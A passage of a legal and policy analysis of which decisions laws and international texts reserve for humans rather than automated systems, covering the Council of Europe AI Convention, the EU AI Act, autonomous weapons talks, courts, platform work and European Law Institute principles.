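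Article 15 has a similar limit. If AI significantly affects someone's enjoyment of human rights, that person must have effective procedural safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law". Unlike Convention 108+, the treaty contains no separate right concerning solely automated decisions. It also does not guarantee human review or a right to have a person decide instead of software. The Council of Europe confirms that no provision is intended to create new human rights. The treaty may still make existing rights easier to use.

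Article 16(4) is the closest the treaty comes to a test for delegation. Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party judges for itself which uses are incompatible, and it need not ban them. A use can also be compatible with human rights and still be a poor candidate for delegation. On Susienka's argument, sentencing by software would be an example, even if the software were accurate.

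Still, the duty to consider a ban has some value because it prevents a government from treating the use of AI as purely a technical choice for each agency. Parties must also report to their conference within two years on how they apply the treaty, so other governments can ask which bans they have considered.

### HUDERIA, the Convention's risk assessment method

The Convention requires parties to identify and reduce the risks of AI but does not prescribe a method. The Council of Europe's AI committee therefore developed HUDERIA, a guide to assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) intends it for public and private use. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, it consists of a general method and COBRA, a set of resources for gathering information about a system's context, design and deployment. The Council of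 Europe (2026) published both parts together in April 2026.

The benefit agency in case (b) could use HUDERIA to assess its fraud score. It would first record what the score is for, which data it uses and whom it could harm. It would then consult people who might be affected, including claimants. Next, it would estimate the severity and likelihood of each harm, such as an investigation that wrongly interrupts someone's benefit, and plan how to prevent or reduce it. The OECD describes the process as iterative, so the agency would have to reassess the risks when the system or its circumstances changed.

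According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the first step also helps users work out whether AI is the right and balanced choice for the problem. The agency could decide at that point not to use a score at all. But HUDERIA provides a procedure for deciding but no criterion, so one agency might conclude that random checks would be fairer, while another with the same facts might conclude that a score would spare more honest claimants an investigation.

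HUDERIA is also voluntary. The website ICTlogy notes that parties to the Convention may use all or part of HUDERIA, or develop something else, as long as they meet the Convention's requirements on managing risk.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is regional law rather than an international agreement, but it also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU and to some whose systems produce output for use there. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), but its provisions apply in stages.

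Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits certain uses of AI. Two of its rules concern whether a person or a machine decides, though most of its prohibitions, such as the one on harmful manipulation, do not. Under the first, an AI system may not predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of her personality, but it may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The second forbids decisions with adverse legal effects that are based solely on the output of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public square. Presumably the police could not arrest a woman merely because a camera had matched her face to a wanted person's.

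The Act otherwise permits high-risk systems, subject to conditions. These include many systems used in credit, hiring and public benefits, as well as safety components in the electricity supply. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by disregarding or overriding its output. Under Article 26, the operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to make the decision. If Article 22 of the GDPR allowed it, a lender could let software refuse thousands of loans a day under a qualified employee's supervision.

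Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an operator uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them for the worse. The operator must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when the system only supports the decision, but it does not entitle people to a new one. It excludes critical infrastructure, so residents in case (d) could not use it to find out why the software had selected their district.

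The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Articles 14 and 26 apply from the same dates. Article 86 concerns only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

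### Experts and civil society on delegation

Some unofficial texts address delegation more directly than the governments' texts do. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a 2017 conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Principle 16 says that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and that the purpose should be to accomplish objectives chosen by humans. The part about objectives resembles Moor's view that people should keep the choice of basic goals. The principle does not specify which humans should choose, so a parliament that approves a ranking of districts for power cuts satisfies it, as does an engineer who leaves the ranking to a model without asking anyone.

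The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the University of Montreal published in 2018 after public consultations, says that a human being must make the final decision, "where time and circumstance permit", whenever it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation. The declaration makes no such exception for the decision to kill, which human beings must always make.

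The exception for urgent cases suits the power cuts in case (d), where an engineer may have only seconds to act. But the main rule is too broad. Child benefit affects a family's quality of life, and an official usually has time to work out the amount, so the declaration, read literally, would require a person to make the final decision in case (a), even though software does the same arithmetic faster and with fewer mistakes.

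The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, published in 2018 by the civil society coalition The Public Voice, give every individual the right to "a final determination made by a person". According to an accompanying memorandum, a person often cannot decide first, for instance when a self-driving car has to react. If such a system fails, the memorandum interprets the right as requiring a person to assess the outcome. This interpretation makes the right workable but much weaker than its wording, because those systems still make the first decision. The guidelines also require an institution to shut down a system if people can no longer control it, which is similar to the Council of Europe's reason for refusing opaque systems.

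The most detailed test in these texts comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation. It is meant for governments in the Americas that are considering using AI or other automated systems in decisions affecting people's rights. EFF bases the test on the Inter-American human rights system, whose main treaty, the American Convention on Human Rights, binds the states that have joined it. EFF's interpretation is not binding, but a claimant could ask a court to adopt it.

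The institution must first state the problem it wants to solve and what it knows about it. It then checks whether it has enough information about the situation and the people affected, and enough data for the system to produce accurate results. If it lacks either, it should not adopt the system. Robodebt would have failed this check because the government did not know what people had earned in each fortnight.

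If the evidence is sufficient, EFF applies a test that human rights courts use for restrictions on rights. The restriction must have a basis in law and a legitimate goal, and the system must be an adequate, necessary and proportionate way to achieve that goal. In case (b), the agency would have to show that its score helps to find fraud and explain why a less intrusive method, such as random checks, would not be enough. The score would hardly be necessary if random checks found nearly as much fraud.

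Experts and affected communities should take part in this assessment, and people should be able to challenge both how the institution carried it out and what it concluded. Allowing challenges to the conclusion gives EFF's test an advantage over HUDERIA, because a thorough assessment can still reach the wrong answer. The test is less helpful when people object to who decides. An accurate, lawful and proportionate system could pass even if some people believed a judge should make the decision. The test also does not cover companies that act purely on their own account.

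### The texts compared

A test for delegation here means a criterion for deciding whether a system may make or support a decision at all.

| Text | Legal force | Decisions covered | Test for delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Political commitment by adhering governments | Public and private uses of AI | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Not binding on member states | Public and private uses of AI | AI must be justified and proportionate; a person makes the final decision if it is hard to reverse or may involve life and death |
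| Council of Europe recommendation of 2020 | Not binding; addresses governments and companies | Uses of algorithmic systems that affect human rights, with or without AI | Refuse systems that risk irreversible damage or are too opaque to control |
| Declaration on social services | Not binding; addresses governments | Public decisions on social services, with or without AI | None |
| Framework Convention | Will bind its parties once in force; they choose how to cover most companies | Uses of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, except in defence | Duty to consider bans on incompatible uses |
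| EU AI Act | Binds developers and operators within its scope | Prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, among others | Only for specific uses, such as predicting crime and live biometric identification |
| Asilomar principle 16 | None | All decisions delegated to AI | None, but people must choose whether to delegate |
| Montreal Declaration | None | Decisions that affect life, quality of life or reputation | A person makes the final decision if time and circumstances permit |
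| Universal Guidelines | None | Decisions about individuals | Right to a final determination by a person |
| EFF baseline | None itself, but based on a binding treaty | Government decisions that affect human rights | Sufficient evidence, a legal basis, a legitimate goal, and an adequate, necessary and proportionate system |

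## Which decisions have states reserved for people in war, courts and work?

Rules on war, courts and work come closer than the general texts to creating reserved decisions, which a person must make however well a machine performs. The effect of such a rule depends on how much of the decision it reserves. For example, a commander might have to approve every target or only the area in which a weapon searches for targets, and a judge might have to weigh the evidence or only sign the judgment.

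### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a person activates the weapon, which then attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a target description. That person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target remotely is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

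The laws of war already bind anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Since 2014, states have debated whether autonomous weapons need further rules, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

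In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven non-binding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for enough interaction between humans and machines to ensure that a weapon's use is lawful, but this interaction can take various forms and happen at various stages of the weapon's life. The principles therefore keep people responsible without requiring that a person choose the target. A state that tested a weapon thoroughly and set its limits could argue that it had complied even if the weapon then picked targets alone.

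Progress beyond these principles has been slow because the CCW works by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing the treaty's 2021 review conference from opening negotiations on binding rules. Two years later, the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the text the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript rather than an official record.

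The text defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, not by what their makers designed them for. Shortly before the group adopted the text, In den Bosch explained that if officers have picked out a particular enemy formation, it counts as a specific group of targets, according to another United Nations transcript. But if they choose only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack, the weapon falls within the definition.

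Choosing among possible targets is thus what makes a weapon autonomous, and the text regulates this decision but does not reserve it for people. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. Under the text, people may exercise control directly or indirectly. It also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable.

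### What is meaningful human control?

Many campaigners want a stricter standard called meaningful human control, a term the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. No treaty defines it. Broadly, it requires someone to understand the weapon, know enough about the particular attack to judge whether it is lawful, and be able to limit or stop it. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls a functional understanding of the system a key component and argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible without meaningful control. On this view, a soldier who approves a target every few seconds because the system recommends it is not in control.

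The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the situation. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) combined elements of both approaches in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgment" in the final negotiations.

Delegations argued at length about the new word order. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, Israel objected that the older phrase implied that a human must control the weapon continuously. It argued that people could exercise judgment earlier, when they design the system, plan the mission or activate the weapon. The United Kingdom also supported the change, because some of the controls that keep an attack lawful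 are technical rather than human. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both judgment and control. Bangladesh was willing to support the general approach but warned that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural".

The wording reflects a disagreement about what a person must control. Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to destroy an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, did not insist on continuous control either. It told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack.

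A warship's crew can let its defences shoot down missiles over empty sea for ten minutes and have a good idea of what they will do without approving each shot. But if an army releases a weapon in a city for a week with instructions to destroy military vehicles, nobody can know what will be next to those vehicles when the weapon attacks.

The ICRC's approach is more practical than requiring a person to approve every shot, and it arguably provides more control, since approval given in two seconds involves little judgment. But it needs limits on time, area and type of target, and the ICRC acknowledged that the measures under discussion set no maximum for area or duration. Under the same rule, one army could leave its weapons searching for targets for ten minutes and another for ten days.

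States also disagree about whether the text adds anything to the law. Türkiye joined the consensus but, according to the United Nations, stated for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The United States praised the text and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply. If these governments are right, the text clarifies how commanders should make lawful decisions but does not reserve any new decisions for them.

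### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted two firmer limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk unlawful attacks, for example on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons.

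The other proposal would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change status.

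These limits would be easier to check than meaningful human control. An inspector could examine which targets a weapon is built to recognise, but would find little evidence of how carefully a commander had paid attention. Under the ban, only a person could choose another person as a target, which would make this a truly reserved decision. An autonomous weapon could still kill the crew of a tank, but the ICRC evidently considers that risk more acceptable than letting the weapon target people directly.

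The draft that the experts considered in August 2026 contained neither limit. Austria said after the final session that the outcome fell well below its expectations, and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The November 2026 review conference

By September 2026, 76 states, including a majority of the treaty's parties, had expressed support for moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked the review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

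The proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules relatively soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, they chose "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

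The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Support looks stronger in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. A year later the vote on a similar resolution was 164 to 6, and the United States voted against it. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution, which the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

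These resolutions are not binding, and voting for one commits a government to less than joining a treaty would. Their supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. It would probably be stricter than anything the CCW's parties could agree on, but the countries that invest most in autonomous weapons might refuse to join. South Africa wants binding negotiations but prefers to keep them within the CCW because it fears deepening divisions.

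### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Some rival governments have agreed more easily on nuclear weapons, though only in political statements. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had gone further in 2022 by promising to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

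The word "informing" matters because a leader who believes missiles are coming may have only minutes to respond. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The 2024 statement would allow software alone to assess such a warning, as long as a person decided whether to launch. The 2022 promise would keep someone like Petrov involved in the assessment as well.

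Other states cannot easily verify either promise, because governments keep the details of nuclear command secret. But leaders have little to gain by handing this decision to a machine. That may be why the United States and China could agree on human control here, while states still argue over how much of it a conventional attack needs.

### Judges

Italy's rule for courts reserves more of the reasoning for people than either of these rules on weapons. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, which took effect on 10 October 2025, requires that when courts use AI, the magistrate makes every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what ruling to make. In Italy, magistrates include prosecutors. The law is binding, and it separately lets the justice ministry regulate AI used to organise the courts, simplify judicial work and handle ancillary administration.

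The law reserves the assessment of facts and evidence for judges. If software decides which witness to believe and the judge signs the resulting draft, she has not done her job, even if she agrees with the result. She may still use software to find precedents or transcribe a hearing. It is less clear whether she may use it to summarize the case file. If the summary leaves out the only email that supports the defendant, the software has in effect assessed part of the evidence, and the judge may never find out.

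Italy is less strict in one respect than France was in 1978, when French law barred automated profiles from judicial decisions that assessed a person's behaviour. An Italian judge may presumably read a risk score if she decides for herself how much weight to give it.

Two international documents from 2025 address AI in courts, but neither binds states. One is a report to the UN General Assembly by Margaret Satterthwaite, the independent expert who serves as UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. She regards access to a human judge as part of a fair trial and wants the judiciary, not the executive or a technology company, to decide whether courts adopt AI. The other is UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, which treat AI as an aid to judges rather than a replacement, an idea similar to the final human determination in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation.

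Very different legal systems support the principle that people should make the final decision in court cases. The non-binding preamble to the EU's AI Act states that final judicial decision-making must remain a human activity. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not replace judges in making rulings, however advanced the technology becomes. China's courts are also among the heaviest users of AI, so a country can reserve rulings for judges and still automate much of the work that leads to them.

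In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge who used a chatbot had made his own decision. He had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy and included the answers in his ruling. The court found no breach of due process because he had already reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot. This test is sensible but hard to apply, since usually only the judge knows when he made up his mind.

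### Should a person decide small claims?

The main argument for a human judge concerns authority. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, entitles people to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Judges get their power from a public appointment, and the law protects them from government pressure. A ministry that controlled the software deciding cases could change thousands of judgments with one update, without pressuring any judge.

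Judges also develop the law by deciding whether to extend an old rule or make an exception when a party argues that the rule does not fit new circumstances. A system trained on past judgments might predict how most judges would respond, but the party is asking the court to depart from those judgments. The dignity argument adds little in minor disputes, such as one over a broken washing machine.

The case for automating small claims is that cost and delay keep many people from using the human judge they are entitled to. Someone owed 300 euros will not spend 400 to recover it, and others may give up if a hearing is a year away. Without software, these people often get no decision at all, so requiring a human judge in every case can protect the quality of judgments while reducing the number of people who get one.

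Germany automates one kind of court case, the payment order, but leaves disputes to judges. The law allows courts to process a creditor's application by machine, without examining whether the debtor owes the money. The debtor has two weeks to object and need not give reasons. If she objects, either party can ask for ordinary proceedings before a judge. If she does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which she can also contest within two weeks.

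This arrangement works because most debts are undisputed, but like Austria's right to object to automated decisions, it has the weakness of treating silence as agreement. A debtor who never responds may end up with an enforceable debt that no judge has considered.

In 2022, Estonia's justice ministry denied that it was developing a robot judge and said that it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps. Estonia is often mentioned as the country that went further in automating court decisions, and press reports in 2019 had described plans for a robot judge that would decide claims of up to 7,000 euros.

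Software that decided disputed claims would need a stronger justification than the German procedure. If a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because of scratches on the floor, someone has to judge whether they are normal wear. The parties could agree to let a system decide, as they can with private arbitration, and their consent might give it the authority it otherwise lacks. But a landlord could make that agreement a condition of the lease. Consent would be more convincing if the parties gave it after the dispute began, when the tenant knew what was at stake and could choose a judge instead.

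### Suspending and dismissing workers

The clearest example in employment is Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. The directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and taxi drivers, whether they are employees or self-employed. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

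Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. The temporary blocks that contributed to Uber's fine would therefore have needed a human decision even if one of the GDPR's exceptions had applied. The platform must also employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override the system, and must protect them from dismissal for doing so.

The directive does not reserve for people decisions about which worker gets the next delivery or how much it pays. A platform might therefore never suspend a courier but automatically offer him so little work that he leaves. He could argue that this was of equivalent detriment, but it would be hard to identify when anyone made the decision. Article 10(5) also does not specify how much thought a person must give to a case before the decision counts as hers.

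The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, chose a weaker global rule. On 12 June 2026 it adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Bot Populi reports that the US and New Zealand governments voted against it and that 14 governments abstained, including those of Japan, India and the United Kingdom.

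The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) will bind only states that ratify it, and it takes effect twelve months after the ILO registers the second ratification. Once it is in force, they must require platforms to tell workers in advance about automated systems that monitor them or generate decisions about their work. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They can also request a review, "as appropriate", if an automated decision withholds their pay, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement.

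States must ensure "appropriate human involvement" when platforms provide these explanations and reviews. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) interprets this as a duty to offer human review. That is the natural reading, but "appropriate" could also allow a person to only supervise software that re-examines cases. Under either reading, the treaty does not reserve the first decision for a person, so an app may dismiss a driver without human involvement unless the driver asks for an explanation or review.

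This flexibility helped to win support. Roberto Suárez Santos, who heads the International Organisation of Employers, welcomed the treaty's respect for national legal systems, according to The Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders*. Privacy International, a campaign group, had criticised a draft for not dealing sufficiently with automated systems (*The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy*). Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that the risks are not exclusive to platforms. The treaty does not protect a warehouse employee whose employer uses the same software to dismiss her.

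### California's law on robot bosses

That employee would have some protection in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on its output, a person must corroborate the decision. Employers may not use output that the person cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

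National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* describes how human review might work. Software examines timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A human reviewer then checks her file and finds that she is on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag to punish her.

The reviewer in this example found the mistake because she consulted evidence other than the timecards. The law does not require this, since she may corroborate the decision with either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. If the timecards are wrong, a reviewer who checks only the timecards will confirm the error.

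The law also does not define "primarily". An employer that relies primarily on a system must notify the worker in writing and have someone corroborate the decision, so it has a reason to claim the system was just one factor among several. Courts will probably have to decide how much influence is too much, as they had to with credit scores in Europe.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and protected independent contractors. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he agreed automated tools could harm workers but objected to requiring notice for even innocuous ones. He also feared that limits on using customer ratings would stop employers from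 rewarding good performance.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed that bill. They argued that treating contractors like employees would make contractors harder and more expensive for small businesses to use, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The 2026 law leaves contractors out. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), unions supported the law, and the state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it.

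### Different reasons for reserving decisions

Nobody can undo a death, but by itself this is a reason to reserve decisions in war for people only if they make fewer fatal mistakes than machines. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, the same concern would be a reason to use the weapon. A permanent ban on letting machines target people therefore also needs a reason that does not depend on error rates, such as the view that a person should bear responsibility for killing.

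In courts, legal authority matters more than whether a mistake can be reversed. A higher court can overturn a mistaken judgment about a debt, but that doesn't give software the authority to issue one. A parliament might grant that authority by creating an automated tribunal for small claims. Where a constitution or a human rights treaty guarantees an independent tribunal, courts would have to decide whether software could be one.

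The rules on work rest mainly on workers' dependence on their employers for income. An employer can reinstate a dismissed worker and repay her lost wages, but she may miss her rent while she waits. This dependence could help explain why California protects employees but not job applicants, who do not yet rely on the employer. It does not explain why the law leaves out contractors, since a driver who earns everything through one app may depend on it more than a shop employee depends on the shop.

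Dependence is also the weakest of these reasons for requiring a human to decide first. A worker dismissed by an automated system might be better off than one dismissed by a hurried manager if she kept her pay until a competent person had reviewed her case. The ILO's choice to require human review afterwards, rather than reserve the decision for a human, could therefore protect workers well, but the treaty does not require platforms to keep paying them while they wait.

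The rules also differ in how far they cover the preparation of a decision. Italy's law covers the assessment of evidence, and the 2022 nuclear statement covers the information that reaches a leader. The CCW text regulates preparation through measures such as testing, but lets the weapon make the final choice of target. Under the EU directive, a person must make the final decision to suspend a worker, but software may assemble the whole case against them. California requires a person to check such a case, but only if the employer relied mainly on the software.

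This difference would matter in case (c), the removal of a child. An Italian judge would herself have to weigh the evidence about the family, including any risk score. But Article 15 applies only to the work of magistrates, so it would not reserve the decision for a person if a social services authority first took the child away in an emergency, as Italian law allows.

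## Which principles allow automation and make someone answer for it?

The rules on war, courts and work begin with decisions that a machine must not make, but commercial law mostly lets a company automate any decision unless a rule forbids it. The company then answers for the outcome much as if its staff had decided. The European Law Institute's guiding principles of 2022 and a United Nations model law of 2024 on automated contracts both follow this approach.

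### Twelve principles for scattered rules

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell found that EU rules on automated decisions were scattered across many laws, covered only part of the field and did not fit together. Some applied to one sector and others to one kind of software, such as ranking systems. The EU has since adopted several laws that were proposals when she wrote, including the AI Act, but the rules are still fragmented. For example, the Platform Work Directive protects couriers but not warehouse employees.

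Her twelve principles apply to any professional use of automated decision-making, public or private. They protect companies and groups as well as individuals and apply even when no personal data is involved, so they would cover the power cuts in case (d). According to a comment in the European Law Institute's *Newsletter Jul Aug 2022* (2022), they fill gaps in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The institute's council approved the principles on 22 April 2022, according to its *Council Decision CD 2022/9* (2022). They appeared in a series for pioneering ideas, which may be more tentative than the institute's other work.

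### Permission under the ordinary law

Principle 1 requires an operator to follow the law that would apply if people made the same decision. If a system cannot comply, legislators or the operator should prohibit, limit or attach conditions to its use. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell gives the example of software that enforces a court order by finding a debtor's bank accounts and seizing the money. The debtor may have a right to challenge the order, and another creditor may have a prior claim. If the software cannot assess such exceptions, it has to wait until the time for raising them has passed.

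Robodebt would have failed this principle, because no official could lawfully have averaged people's income either. But the principle only extends existing law to machines, so a company that may turn down a supplier without giving a reason may also let software do so.

As a general rule, principle 2 bars anyone from denying a decision legal effect just because it is automated. Suppose a public body uses software to shortlist bidders for a contract. To overturn the shortlist, a losing bidder has to show that the software misapplied the criteria, not merely that no person read her bid. Legislators can make exceptions, as the EU did when it barred online platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

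Principle 2 is hard to reconcile with public law in countries such as Germany, where an authority needs a legal provision before it fully automates a decision. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell therefore lets special rules for public bodies prevail and wants closer scrutiny of public functions that affect people's rights. In practice, automation is allowed by default mainly for private operators.

Existing law may need little change to work this way. The European Law Institute later examined several EU consumer directives and concluded that most of the changes they needed were minor, according to its *ELI Provides Framework on the Use of Automated Decision Making*.

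### Attribution and risk

Principle 3 attributes a system's output to its operator, which makes the output legally the operator's act. If a company's recruitment program chooses a candidate and sends her a job offer, the company has made the offer, even if another firm wrote the program or supplied the data. The offer could still be void, or the company excused from liability, but the company must prove that the system failed even though the company took care. The offer remains the company's act even if it proves this.

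Principle 7 covers damage, such as a window broken by a university's mail drone, where nobody disputes a decision but somebody has to pay for the repair. It allocates this risk to the operator, because the operator controls the system and benefits from it. However, the operator does not always have to pay. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell favours liability without fault only for high-risk systems. For other systems, the operator would be liable only if it was at fault, so a person harmed by a carefully tested system might recover nothing. The principle therefore closes less of the responsibility gap than its wording suggests.

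People can use these rules only if they know how decisions about them were made. Operators must disclose that a decision is automated unless this is obvious (principle 4), be able to trace how the system reached a particular decision (principle 5), and not use the system's complexity to excuse giving no reasons (principle 6). In one of the paper's examples, a group of taxpayers alleges that a fraud score systematically rates foreigners as riskier. The tax authority must then be able to trace every decision they challenge. An expert group that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell draws on went further, proposing that when records are missing, courts should presume whatever the records would have helped the victim prove, unless the other side disproves it.

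### A human route to exercise rights

Principle 8 requires a human alternative when automation would prevent someone from exercising a right. For example, an insurer might let customers report changes in their circumstances only through an app with a fixed list of options. A customer whose change is not listed cannot claim the lower premium she is due, even though no automated decision has denied it to her. The insurer has to give her a person to contact.

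If a decision would cause irreversible harm, principle 8 requires the operator to let people challenge it before the system carries it out. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell imagines a platform that closes an artist's account and deletes all her work after a third infringement in one week. The artist needs the account to file a complaint, and even a successful complaint would not restore her files.

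Principle 10 provides for human review of "selected significant decisions" when the affected person requests it. The selection depends on a decision's legal effects, whether they are reversible and how seriously they affect the person. For instance, if an app dismisses a driver for completing fewer than five rides in a week, she could explain to a reviewer that her phone had failed. Where no law requires review, however, the operator chooses which decisions qualify and sets the conditions, so it has a reason to offer few reviews if it expects many of its decisions to be overturned.

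Human oversight under principle 9 applies to the system as a whole rather than to each decision. A recruitment program needs regular checks for bias, while software that assigns classrooms needs only occasional checks. The principle relies on supervisors to notice mistakes, but they sometimes miss them.

### Effects beyond the single decision

Under principle 11, operators should consider the wider effects of their systems, and principle 12 adjusts all the others to the level of risk. In one example, a delivery platform cuts a driver's pay by 30 percent unless she beats the previous week's average delivery time by at least 2 percent. If every driver just meets the target, a 30-minute delivery has to take less than 18 minutes after half a year. Each pay calculation may be correct and traceable, yet drivers have more and more accidents as they hurry.

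The institute's separate model rules for public bodies require an authority to examine such effects through an impact assessment. Craig (2022), in *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, explains that a supervisory authority would oversee the process and that the rules set out when someone could bring a legal challenge. This outside supervision addresses a weakness of Canada's directive, under which departments score their own systems. The agency in case (b) would have to defend its fraud score to a body that does not share the agency's interest in using it.

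### The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting

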